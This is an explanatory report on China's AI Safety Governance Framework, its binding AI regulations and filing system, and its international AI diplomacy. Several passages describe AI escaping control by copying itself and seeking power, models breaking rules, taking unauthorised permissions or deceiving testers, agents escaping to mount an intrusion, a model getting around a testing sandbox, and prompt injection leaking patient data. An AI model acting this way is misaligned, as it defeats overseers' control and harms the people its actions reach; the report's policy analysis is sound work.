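# China's AI Safety Governance Framework and its domestic AI rules as a model for other countries

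## Who makes China's AI rules, and which of them are binding

The AI Safety Governance Framework ("the Framework") is a non-binding document from a Chinese standards committee that sorts the risks of artificial intelligence and pairs them with countermeasures. Version 1.0 came out in September 2024, and the current version, 3.0, came out on 14 September 2026. Separate regulations set the duties that Chinese companies have to meet, so a government that copied only the Framework would get a catalogue of risks and advice without those duties.

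### The regulator and its committees

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issues binding rules in its own name. It also guides work on the Framework by National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. They place both TC260 and CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre for computer incidents, under the CAC. TC260 and CNCERT/CC released version 2.0 of the Framework together in September 2025.

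A year later, TC260 was listed as the only publisher. The release notice on the CAC's WeChat channel, Cyberspace China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), credits the CAC with guidance and two other state institutes with help in drafting, but does not mention CNCERT/CC. The omission probably matters little, because CNCERT/CC was still among the drafters of TC260's *Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2026), a January draft on the safe use of AI applications. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and two of the big state banks also helped to draft it, so some of the companies this guidance is meant for also help to write it.

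TC260 is not the only body that works on AI standards. In June 2026 China published seven national standards on how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) identify themselves, find one another and call on tools. Zhou (2026) reports in *MIIT: Standards to Drive Innovation in Agents* that the industry ministry brought together more than 70 companies, universities and institutes to write them, and that a different committee, the AI arm of the national information technology standards body, is promoting them. The CAC has firmer control over AI safety. After version 2.0 of the framework came out, the newsletter Geopolitechs argued in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the CAC keeps its influence over the subject through TC260 and the framework's yearly update.

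"AI safety" in a Chinese document may not mean what a researcher in London or San Francisco would mean by it, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (a system does no harm) and security (nobody can attack it or steal from it). The bilingual cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates *anquan* as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* uses "Security" for the same title, and the English text of a set of 2025 industry pledges, in ITHome's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework Released* (2025), uses both words. The Framework itself covers both meanings, including stolen model weights and AI that escapes human control.

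### Three layers of rules

China's binding AI rules are its laws and regulations, whose structure the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences describes in Legal Daily's *China Proposes Faster Legislation for the Healthy Development of AI* (2026). General statutes such as the Civil Code and the Criminal Law set the broad framework. Laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information add detail, and the revised Cybersecurity Law includes clauses on AI. Departmental rules, which rank below these laws, specifically cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Agencies such as the CAC can issue them without a vote in the legislature, which helps explain how China regulated generative AI within months of ChatGPT's release.

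Technical standards come next, and their force varies. The state can make a standard mandatory. Companies can choose whether to follow the others, unless a regulation or a regulator uses them to judge compliance. The seven agent standards carry the code GB/Z, which China uses for guidance documents rather than mandatory standards. The number of standards is growing quickly, and *The Agent Internet Moves from Concept to Reality* (Zhu, 2026) reports that officials are coordinating 146 national standards projects on AI.

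The Framework belongs to the third layer, guidance. Wen Yuheng, who researches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that it is not mandatory law but that regulators can use it to assess companies (Huaqiao Net, *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!*, 2026). Wen therefore thinks companies do well to meet it before they are assessed, and expects those that follow it to win more trust from customers. This is one scholar's interpretation, not an official statement of how inspectors behave, but it fits a system in which one agency both guides the advice and enforces the rules.

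### The four main regulations

The CAC built the binding rules piece by piece, each time in response to a problem that was already visible. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the first three steps.

The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, after public anger had grown over shopping platforms that charged customers different prices and delivery companies whose algorithms put their riders under pressure. The provisions introduced China's register of algorithms, which covers those with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", meaning those that can influence what people think or move them to act together. Who must file still depends on that wording.

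The provisions on deep synthesis followed in January 2023, after a wave of deepfakes and related fraud. They cover technology that generates text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Providers must label what their systems produce and protect personal information in the training data.

The Interim Measures, which the CAC released in July 2023, are the most important of the four for general-purpose AI. They apply to generative AI services offered to the public, but not to research, development or uses that do not face the public. Output must not contradict "core socialist values". Providers must put a public service through a security review, register its algorithms, take steps against discrimination throughout the system's life, and disclose information that bears on users' trust and choice. The final text was softer than the first draft. The CAC dropped a requirement to retrain a model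 within three months of learning that certain content had become illegal. It also replaced a duty to prevent false information with a duty to reduce it, because no language model could meet the original requirement. The measures still treat the maker of a model and the developer of an app built on it as the same kind of "provider". They also make no separate provision for open-source models, even though the makers of these models often cannot see what others do with them.

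The labelling rules have applied since September 2025 and extend the 2023 duty. They require AI-generated content to carry both an explicit label that people can notice and an implicit one embedded in the file's data. Beijing's internet regulator says it now enforces both requirements, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Ten Measures to Make Agents More Capable* (2026). In a 2026 campaign against AI misuse, the regulator acted against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps and removed about 92,800 items of illegal content. The city is also implementing newer rules for chatbots that imitate a human companion, so there are now more than four binding regulations.

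These rules are stricter about some harms than others. Asia Society points out that the checks before launch focus on controlling information, while for a harm such as algorithmic discrimination, the provider audits itself and no outside body has to confirm the result. Sheehan and Singer likewise see control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The extreme risks that take up more and more of the Framework have had no comparable place in the binding rules.

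### How filing works

In practice, companies encounter these rules through filing. The Interim Measures do not cover a laboratory that only trains a model or a firm that uses one only internally. A company must file if it offers the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion or mobilise people, and it starts with its local cyberspace office.

The next step depends on whose model the service runs on. A provider with its own model must go through the full procedure and complete its filing with the national CAC. A developer whose app calls an already filed model, for instance through a programming interface, only needs to register with the local office. Most small developers build on someone else's model, so they avoid the full procedure.

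The Interim Measures call for the authorities to review the security of the service. The clearest standard the service must meet is the ban on content that contradicts "core socialist values". The older algorithm register relies on documents from the company, which states the form of its service, the field of application and the type of algorithm, and attaches a self-assessment report.

Once a service is live, its operator must show the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. A provider that cannot complete the filing has no number to show, so "filing" works much more like a licence than the word suggests. The CAC's latest notice, *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* (2026), lists only successful filings, not how often the CAC turns a service away or on what grounds.

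By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration. September and October brought 133 new filings, including three services that run on the phone itself and one human-like companion service. TMTPost's *CAC: 988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by 30 June* (2026) reported 988 filings and 598 registrations at the end of June. Filings thus rose by about a quarter in four months and registrations by about 60%, which suggests that much of the growth now comes from products built on existing models. The procedure is not cutting off the supply of new services, but these totals don't measure how strict the review is, because outsiders don't know how many applicants failed, gave up or changed their product to pass.

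### From guidance to obligation

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024. The English text, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), presents it as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for other countries. The Framework's clearest effects were within China, where TC260 published a draft "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)" in January 2025. The draft sets out the existing and future technical standards needed to put the Framework into practice. Sheehan and Singer write that some of these standards, those for labelling AI-generated content, were finished and in effect by October 2025. They compare the Framework to the voluntary risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

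The sequence may partly reflect guidance becoming binding, but labelling is weak evidence of this. Providers of deep synthesis had been required to label since January 2023, some twenty months before Framework 1.0, so regulators would have needed a common technical method for labels anyway. The same caution applies to risk grading. TC260 called for drafters of a grading standard ten days after version 2.0 came out, but Asia Society had already described work on national standards for classifying algorithms by risk before the Framework existed. The January map is better evidence, because TC260 drew it up expressly to implement the Framework. It shows that the committee uses the Framework to organise its programme of standards. It is harder to say whether any given duty would exist without the Framework, though the labelling duty very likely would.

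### The agent guidelines of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency) and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on AI agents, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported. *Agents Land Faster as "Digital Employees" Enter Every Trade* (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2026) cites survey figures showing that the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026.

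The document is softly worded, although three powerful agencies signed it and its title, "Implementation Opinions", sounds like an order. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the typical verbs are "study", "explore", "encourage" and "support". The guidelines call for a clear distinction between decisions that only the user may take, decisions an agent may take with the user's permission and decisions it may take alone, and they would leave the final say with the user. They do not specify which category covers, say, making a payment or deleting a file. The safety chapter sets no fines of its own, and the nearest thing to a sanction is a voluntary credit rating run by industry bodies.

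The guidelines are firmest on sensitive sectors and key industries, where the CAC's offices and the sector's own regulator are to decide where agents may operate, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". The binding force therefore comes from other rules, existing or still to be written, which the guidelines instruct officials to use. For everyday uses such as entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely on companies' self-assessment and on the platforms. Geopolitechs expects agents in finance, medicine or government to face much stricter filing and testing than office assistants. That is a fair forecast of where regulators are heading, but the guidelines themselves do not impose those duties. Five months later, Beijing's city government published its own measures on agents, which still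 referred to "exploring" a system of graded supervision.

So the agent guidelines belong in the third layer with the Framework, but closer to the top, because they come from ministries with enforcement powers rather than a standards committee.

### A general AI law

China has no general AI law. Plans for one go back at least to June 2023, when the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of submitting a draft to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Asia Society's sources thought at the time that a first draft might take until late 2024. On 11 May 2026 the State Council promised in its new annual plan to speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The legislature's standing committee was more reserved in its own plan, published the same day. It said that the responsible bodies should proceed with research and drafting, and that it would take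 up the result as circumstances allowed.

The NDRC, the planning agency, has sounded more eager. In July a spokesman said that work on the "AI Law" would move faster, according to ITHome's *NDRC: Legislative Process for the AI Law Will Speed Up* (2026). On 3 November another NDRC official promised quicker progress on a basic and comprehensive law, with separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no unified national AI statute. The project has therefore gone beyond academic study, but neither the legislature nor the cabinet has committed to a date.

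The delay is partly deliberate. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi defends regulating one field at a time first and writing the general law once China understands the technology, its uses and the lessons of its own supervision well enough. He thinks a comprehensive law passed too early might amount to empty principles. One of his priorities for the next three to five years is to move the requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking legislation, which would give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

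## What the Framework says, and how it changed from version 1.0 to 3.0

The Framework is a reference for people who manage AI risks. It pairs what could go wrong with an AI system with technical countermeasures, then adds organisational or regulatory measures and guidelines for developing, running or using the system. Cyberspace China's release note for version 3.0 summarises this approach as risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance. The approach dates from 2024 and has changed much less than the list of risks, which now gives far more space to AI that acts on its own.

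### From risk to countermeasure

TC260's version 1.0 lists 26 risks, 21 technical countermeasures and ten governance measures, and ends with a table matching the measures to the risks. For hallucination, where a model presents invented content as fact, the technical measures are making the system easier to explain and predict and following secure development standards. The governance measures are research on explainability and a "responsible" system for research and development. Under the guidelines, developers test the model and write up the results, service providers make sure that users understand how accurate the product is, and ordinary users keep their expectations realistic.

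The table matches risks to measures less closely than it appears to. A single instruction, to adopt development standards that remove as many flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible, covers five of the six risks from models and algorithms, including bias and theft of the model. For harm from a model's mistakes in medicine or finance, the table lists a measure on tracing the end use of AI, which is meant to keep AI out of the manufacture of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This may be a slip, since the measure printed just above it, limiting a service to its intended uses, fits much better.

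These measures also contain no test scores, so a company can't tell from them when it has done enough. TC260 wanted the state to register AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but gave no figure.

### Two classes of risk in version 1.0

Version 1.0 has two classes of risk, though some commentators wrongly list three. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, that is, from models and algorithms, data, and computing systems. Application risks come from its use, and TC260 sorted them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. They range from staff typing trade secrets into a chatbot to propaganda that interferes in another country's affairs.

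One of the inherent risks the Framework lists is that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. This risk has more to do with China's position in the world than with the technology. TC260 kept the entry in version 3.0 and added services to the supplies that might be cut off. Many governments worry about depending on foreign suppliers, but one that copied this entry unchanged would also adopt China's side of a trade dispute.

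Loss of control came last on the 2024 list, under ethical risks, next to discrimination and changes in the social order. The official English text describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the scenario more cautiously, as one that could not be ruled out. The matching countermeasure is one sentence on emergency controls for AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure. Such controls would help engineers shut down a faulty system in a power grid, but would do little about a model that had copied itself to servers elsewhere.

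### What version 2.0 added

In September 2025 TC260 added a third class of risk, derivative risks, to cover AI's wider effects on society. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng gives employment and ethics as examples in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Version 1.0 had dealt with jobs in half a sentence, alongside changing views on fertility and education.

Loss of control moved into the new class, and the scenario became more specific. According to The Straits Times, version 2.0 describes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which the AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. People might not react in time to such a leap. TC260 also added a governance principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control.

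Chinese experts treated the principle as the main change. In an earlier China Daily article, Wang Yingchun called it the significant shift from version 1.0 and linked it to a new appendix on trustworthy AI. The appendix calls for ultimate human control and for value alignment, meaning that AI systems should behave in line with human values. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the principle has to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. Hong also said in China Daily that China was responding to "consensus concepts" such as trustworthy AI. If so, the appendix partly follows ideas already circulating internationally, so similar wording in another country's rules would be poor evidence that the country had copied China.

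Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 covers catastrophic risks more fully, including the spread of knowledge about weapons. Version 1.0 already contained the basic worry, that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to design, make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also contained the main remedy, which is to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of the training set. This filtering depends on the developer, and it gives less protection once other people can retrain the model on their own data or connect it to a search engine.

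### Agents and robots in version 3.0

TC260 kept the three classes in version 3.0 but gave agents and "embodied AI" their own headings among the application risks. Embodied AI acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles and other machines. According to the preface, TC260 added the headings because over the previous year AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and assistants once used by a few specialists had reached the general public.

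The four agent risks each correspond to a part of how an agent works. An agent acts under somebody's identity and permissions, which an attacker can hijack or an administrator can set too broadly. It plans a series of steps, and may misunderstand the goal or drift from it. It calls on tools and other software, any of which may be compromised. It also stores memories, which can be false, poisoned or stolen. For embodied AI, the entries cover sensors that misread their surroundings, machines that injure people, users who become emotionally dependent on humanlike devices, and failures that spread through a group of robots.

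Wen sees a structural shift in these headings. China Daily quotes him as arguing that in the internet era people projected real-world practices and information into cyberspace, whereas what agents do online now affects the physical world. This describes robots well, and also agents that control machinery or spend money. But much of the agent list would be familiar to a cybersecurity engineer, because stolen credentials and compromised plug-ins are much older than language models.

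Agents get more space than any other kind of system. The new appendix on managing their risks takes up about nine pages in Chinese, compared with about six for all the technical countermeasures in the main text. TC260 also rearranged the guidelines, which in version 1.0 were addressed to developers, service providers, users in key areas and general users, to follow the stages of a system's life: developing the model, building and deploying an application, operating it, and using it. That should suit an organisation such as a hospital, which may adapt a model, run the resulting service and use it.

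### Loss of control in version 3.0

By 2026, TC260 had expanded its treatment of loss of control from one entry about the future to related entries in three categories of risk. The derivative risks still include the possibility that AI escapes human control. The inherent risks now include models that may break rules to complete a task, take permissions or resources without authorisation, or deceive the people who test them, and a box cites industry reports of such unexpected behaviour. The application risks include an agent that starts a cyberattack by itself while pursuing a legitimate goal. Developers can test for these model and agent behaviours today, but they could hardly have tested for the self-aware AI in version 1.0.

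In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It therefore calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control. The opening principles also include research on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, and threats to human survival are now listed with threats to national security among the dangers that require a timely response.

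In July 2026 Chinese leader Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reported. Two months later, the Framework's principle on preventing loss of control used much the same wording, which suggests that the concern has political backing. The principle calls in general terms for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but it does not name a level of capability at which developers should stop.

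### Open and closed models

The Framework's treatment of open-source AI has changed. In 2024 TC260 recommended sharing technology under open-source terms to make China's supply chain more diverse and secure. The closest it came to listing open-source AI as a risk was a warning that flaws in a foundation model could spread to products built on it. Version 2.0 added the abuse of open models as a risk, which Sheehan and Singer counted among the growing concerns behind the text. But the countermeasure was little more than a call for stronger assessment, and testing a model before release with its safeguards in place can't show everything people will do with it after removing them.

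In version 3.0, TC260 compares the weaknesses of closed and open models. The maker of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, so the rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit, users cannot adjust them, and the model may misjudge a situation. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the maker cannot repair every copy.

Evidence supports both halves of this comparison. The Straits Times reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. The comparison is also convenient for China, whose developers promote open-weight models as tools that security teams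 can inspect and modify. The two sets of weaknesses are not always equally serious, because a company can correct a closed model that refuses too much, but nobody can recall an open model that helps with an attack.

Version 3.0 seems to go further than its predecessor on countermeasures. In the television interview with Wen that Huaqiao Net published, the interviewer described prohibited acts, or "red lines", for downloading and using open models. Such rules partly fix the weakness of assessing only a model's maker, because they also cover people who modify the model. But the document is non-binding, and a regulator would struggle to notice someone breaking the rules on a private computer. Testing also has gaps. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC data and technology centre that helped to draft version 3.0, told the state broadcaster CCTV that China urgently needed regular professional tests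 for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails.

### How risk grading works

Classification identifies the kind of risk, and grading sets how much protection a particular use of AI needs. Version 1.0 already called for graded management based on a system's features, functions and uses, and version 2.0 added principles for grading. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, treats these principles and the finer classification of risks as the two main changes in version 2.0.

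The Framework grades risk by three factors. The setting matters because a wrong answer can do more damage in an operating theatre than in a video game. The system's level of intelligence matters because software that plans and acts alone leaves people fewer chances to catch a mistake. The scale of use affects how many people one fault can reach. TC260 kept all three factors in version 3.0 and tied the countermeasures to the resulting grade. Wen describes this as a moving balance, in which safeguards tighten if developers discover a high risk and loosen if the risk turns out to be low.

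The three factors can support different grades for the same system. A diagnostic tool in one small hospital has a sensitive use but few users, while a recipe chatbot may have a hundred million users but little capacity to harm them. Two assessors could easily disagree about which deserves the higher grade, so companies need more detailed rules than a list of three factors. A draft standard of July 2026 develops the scheme, but companies are not required to follow a draft.

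### An agent that books hospital appointments

Suppose a hospital introduces an AI agent that books, moves and cancels appointments through the hospital's scheduling software. The table below sorts some likely problems into version 3.0's classes and lists the closest countermeasures from version 1.0. The scenario is illustrative and does not come from the Framework.

| What could go wrong | Class in version 3.0 | Countermeasure in version 1.0 |
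|---|---|---|
| The agent confirms an appointment that does not exist | Inherent: hallucination | Secure development standards; more explainable and predictable systems |
| A message with hidden instructions makes it reveal another patient's details | Inherent: injection attack | A safeguard on the output of sensitive personal information |
| It can open medical records that it does not need | Application: agent identity and permissions | Limits on the service; removal of features open to abuse |
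| It cancels a scan that the patient only wanted to move | Application: agent reasoning and planning | Emergency controls for AI in areas that affect health |
| The hospital closes its telephone line, and patients without smartphones lose access | Derivative: effects on society | Data filtering and output checks against discrimination |

The countermeasures work best in the middle of the table. An agent without access to medical records cannot leak them, whatever its instructions. Emergency controls would help less with the cancelled scan, because staff may not learn of the mistake until the patient arrives. Requiring a person to confirm every cancellation would prevent more harm. The measure in the last row has almost nothing to do with the problem, because filtering data will not reopen a telephone line.

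The guidelines fill some of these gaps. Under version 1.0, the hospital counts as a user in a key area, so it should keep the agent under human authorisation, avoid relying on it completely, and be ready to switch back quickly to human staff. The company that supplies the service should explain its limits and report safety incidents to the authorities. Patients should avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily, though this is hard when they have to explain why an appointment is urgent.

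The agent's grade would depend on how the hospital uses it, though the medical setting raises the risk in any case. A trial in one clinic, where staff approve each change, would deserve a fairly low grade for health care, while the same software cancelling appointments without approval on a national platform would deserve a much higher one. The grade should then determine how thorough the checks on the system are. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another institute that worked on version 3.0, described to CCTV a combination of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

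### A long list without an order

Version 3.0 grades uses of AI but does not rank the risks it lists, so with a high grade the hospital would know to take more care but not which problem to fix first. Badly labelled training data has the same rank on the list as an agent that attacks computer networks by itself. Version 2.0 already had this weakness, with nearly thirty risks in no order of priority, and the list in 3.0 is longer. TC260 gives seventeen inherent risks, and the headings on agents, embodied AI and cyberattacks add at least eleven more.

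Experienced regulators may not mind such a broad catalogue, since it makes them less likely to overlook something, but an agency with a dozen staff would have more trouble with it. The Framework comes closest to setting a priority in its principle on preventing loss of control, where TC260 singles out agents' uncontrolled behaviour as a "prominent" risk. Beyond that, a government that wanted to begin with the five or six most urgent risks would have to choose them itself.

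## How China presents the Framework and its rules abroad

China offers other governments the Framework to consult, its regulatory experience to learn from, and institutions to join. That experience includes binding rules, such as those on filing and labelling, though Chinese scholars describe these in far more detail than Chinese diplomats do. The institutions, the newest of which is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), are so far based on general principles.

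### The Framework in English

TC260 published version 1.0 in Chinese and English. The day after its release, the Chinese government's English website carried *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), an article from the state news agency Xinhua that listed "opening up to cooperation for joint governance" among the Framework's principles. The article's title uses "security" where TC260 uses "safety", so a foreign official who searches for one term may miss documents that use the other.

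Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Framework is meant to carry out, on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas investment and infrastructure. Under the Initiative, AI should serve people, countries should proceed by consensus, and the United Nations should have a body for AI governance. Countries should also assess and classify the risks of AI, and the Framework is an example of how one committee did so. But a government could endorse the Initiative and still classify risks in its own way, especially as respect for national sovereignty is another of the Initiative's principles.

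The Framework's passages on international cooperation have changed along with Chinese diplomacy. Version 1.0 recommends sharing best practices. Version 2.0 names the UN, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. Version 3.0 names WAICO, which China had not yet proposed when version 1.0 came out. Readers who consult the current version for its list of risks will therefore also find a reference to an organisation that China founded and hosts.

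State media make the Framework sound more official than it is. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an English article for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Lin (2025) attributes version 2.0 to "the Chinese government" and writes that China seeks to establish "an AI governance model". *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (People's Daily, 2026), which the Communist Party's main newspaper released through an international press-release service, counts versions 1.0 and 2.0 among the "international public goods" that China provides. The Framework is advice from a standards committee, but neither article mentions that it is non-binding, so a foreign reader could easily mistake it for China's AI law.

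### Domestic rules as experience

After the release of version 3.0, Li Yangchun, whose institute helped draft it, told CCTV that China's approach offers the world a practical reference for AI safety governance. Li cited the Framework's regular updates, China's help for developing countries, and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies make and correct mistakes under supervision. Li did not mention filing, the part of the system that Chinese regulators have the most experience with. Sandboxes are also an odd lesson to take from China, since Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016.

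Officials often call China's contribution a *Zhongguo fang'an*. At a briefing on 17 June 2026, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of the state planning agency, spoke about China's contributions to global AI governance. Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026) translates his wording as "Chinese solutions", while China Daily uses "Chinese proposals". *Fang'an* can mean either, but "solutions" sounds more final than "proposals", which are open to negotiation.

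The phrase also appears in the title of *Global AI Governance and the Chinese Solution* (2024), a Chinese-language draft by Gu, Liu and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the technology company Alibaba. It is the most detailed account of the domestic rules written with an international debate in mind. Gu, Liu and colleagues name the Interim Measures, the provisions on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and the standard for labelling AI-generated content. They describe the filing of models as the industry's main way of putting the safety requirements into practice, and give a threshold of at least a 95% pass rate on a test set of at least 4,000 questions.

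A foreign regulator could use a figure like that by writing its own questions and setting its own pass rate. It would also have to decide what counts as a good answer, which in China depends partly on political content rules that many governments would not want.

Gu and colleagues present the domestic rules as Chinese practice and do not ask other countries to adopt filing. They use the heading "Chinese solution" for the Global AI Governance Initiative. They recommend that countries make their regulatory frameworks compatible and discuss recognising each other's test results, and they warn against regulating too far ahead of the technology. Alibaba employs two of the four authors, develops the Qwen models and sells cloud services abroad, so it would benefit if foreign regulators accepted Chinese tests and kept their own rules light.

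Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai are more open about the competition. In *Trends in Global AI Governance*, Yao and colleagues (2026) write that China and the United States both settle their testing systems, compliance templates and risk classes at home, then promote them abroad to draw other countries into their own ecosystems. They also insist that China should not make technical aid conditional on adopting a particular regulatory system. The two positions are compatible, because a ministry that runs its services on Chinese models and sends its staff to Chinese courses may find Chinese templates the most convenient to use, even if nobody requires it to.

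The Foreign Ministry keeps to principles in its statements on WAICO. Its account of the founding ceremony, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), refers to the UN Charter, a people-centred approach and benefits for all humanity. Yicai's *China Takes the Lead in Ratifying the WAICO Agreement* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke in November of practical cooperation and a fair system of global governance. Neither statement cites the Interim Measures, filing or labelling. In *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), the ministry's report of a July press conference, its AI coordinator Sun Xiaobo likewise cites the Global AI Governance Initiative and the plan that followed it. One probable reason for keeping to principles is that China promises to respect other countries' sovereignty, so it cannot easily recommend its own censorship-related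 rules to them.

Xi came a little closer to discussing domestic regulation when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), a summary of reporting by Caixin, he said that China would improve its laws, regulations, policy frameworks, application standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. This list shows foreign lawmakers that China favours regulation, but it does not give them provisions they could put in a bill.

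### The plans of 2025

China followed the 2023 Initiative with more practical documents, including the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented at the same annual conference in July 2025. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes the plan as a thirteen-point road map that covers safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, with the UN as the "main channel" for governance. The plan is more specific than the Initiative about what countries should work on together, but it still places no duties on companies.

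The AI+ International Cooperation Initiative followed in September 2025. It takes its name from China's domestic "AI+" policy, which aims to bring AI into every industry, and focuses more on using AI than on regulating it. By August 2026 China had added an action plan on AI cooperation and development. People's Daily reported that the plan's eight areas include sharing open-source AI and coordinating the development of rules and standards.

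China has won broad support for the general aims of this programme. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. China and Zambia also co-chair a group of friends on the subject. A government could support these efforts because it wants training and computing power, even if it has no opinion of China's filing system.

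The regional agreements are closer to regulation. Yao and colleagues report that ministers from China and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, agreed to work towards an AI safety network for assessing algorithms, warning of risks from models, detecting deepfakes and responding to emergencies. A separate China–ASEAN initiative of December 2025 includes a chapter on AI governance that covers safety standards and the drafting of policies and regulations. China and African countries also agreed in 2025 to exchange views on safety standards. TC260 and the CAC have worked on these subjects at home, so Chinese officials would bring finished texts to the discussion. As described, though, the agreements commit the partners to talk and cooperate, not to adopt those texts.

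### Training for developing countries

Training may bring foreign officials into closer contact with Chinese regulation than any declaration does. In his July speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. That is about 1,000 a year for more than a hundred countries, but it would far exceed some earlier efforts. An October 2025 workshop in Shanghai, the third in a series on AI capacity-building, had 38 participants from 21 countries.

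That workshop covered inclusive development, global governance, ethics, industrial applications and education, and participants also visited research institutes and companies. Governance was therefore a large part of the course, but it is unclear from the list of subjects whether anyone explained how to run a filing system or check labels. The China–Africa internet forum has also made training in cybersecurity, the digital economy and AI governance a lasting programme. The CAC is largely responsible for these subjects in China, so this programme is a more natural place to teach domestic rules.

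Much of the other training is technical. Huawei plans to train 20,000 young people in Peru, and Chinese institutions have helped Colombia's education ministry train teachers, starting with a group of 125. Such courses can make people familiar with Chinese products while teaching them little about Chinese law.

China also plans AI application centres with ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League, the Latin American and Caribbean group CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It wants to bring MAZU, its AI weather-warning system, to 30 countries. Seven were operating it by April 2026, according to Yao and colleagues. MAZU may be the most useful part of China's offer for a country exposed to floods, which can use it without deciding how to regulate chatbots.

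### WAICO

Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, as the state broadcaster reported in CCTV News's *More Countries Sign the WAICO Agreement* (2026). China now counts 38 founding members. The list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* has 37 names, one fewer than the official total:

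| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
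| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No G7 or European Union member is on the list, and neither is India. The list does include several large democracies, such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, so it extends beyond China's closest political partners.

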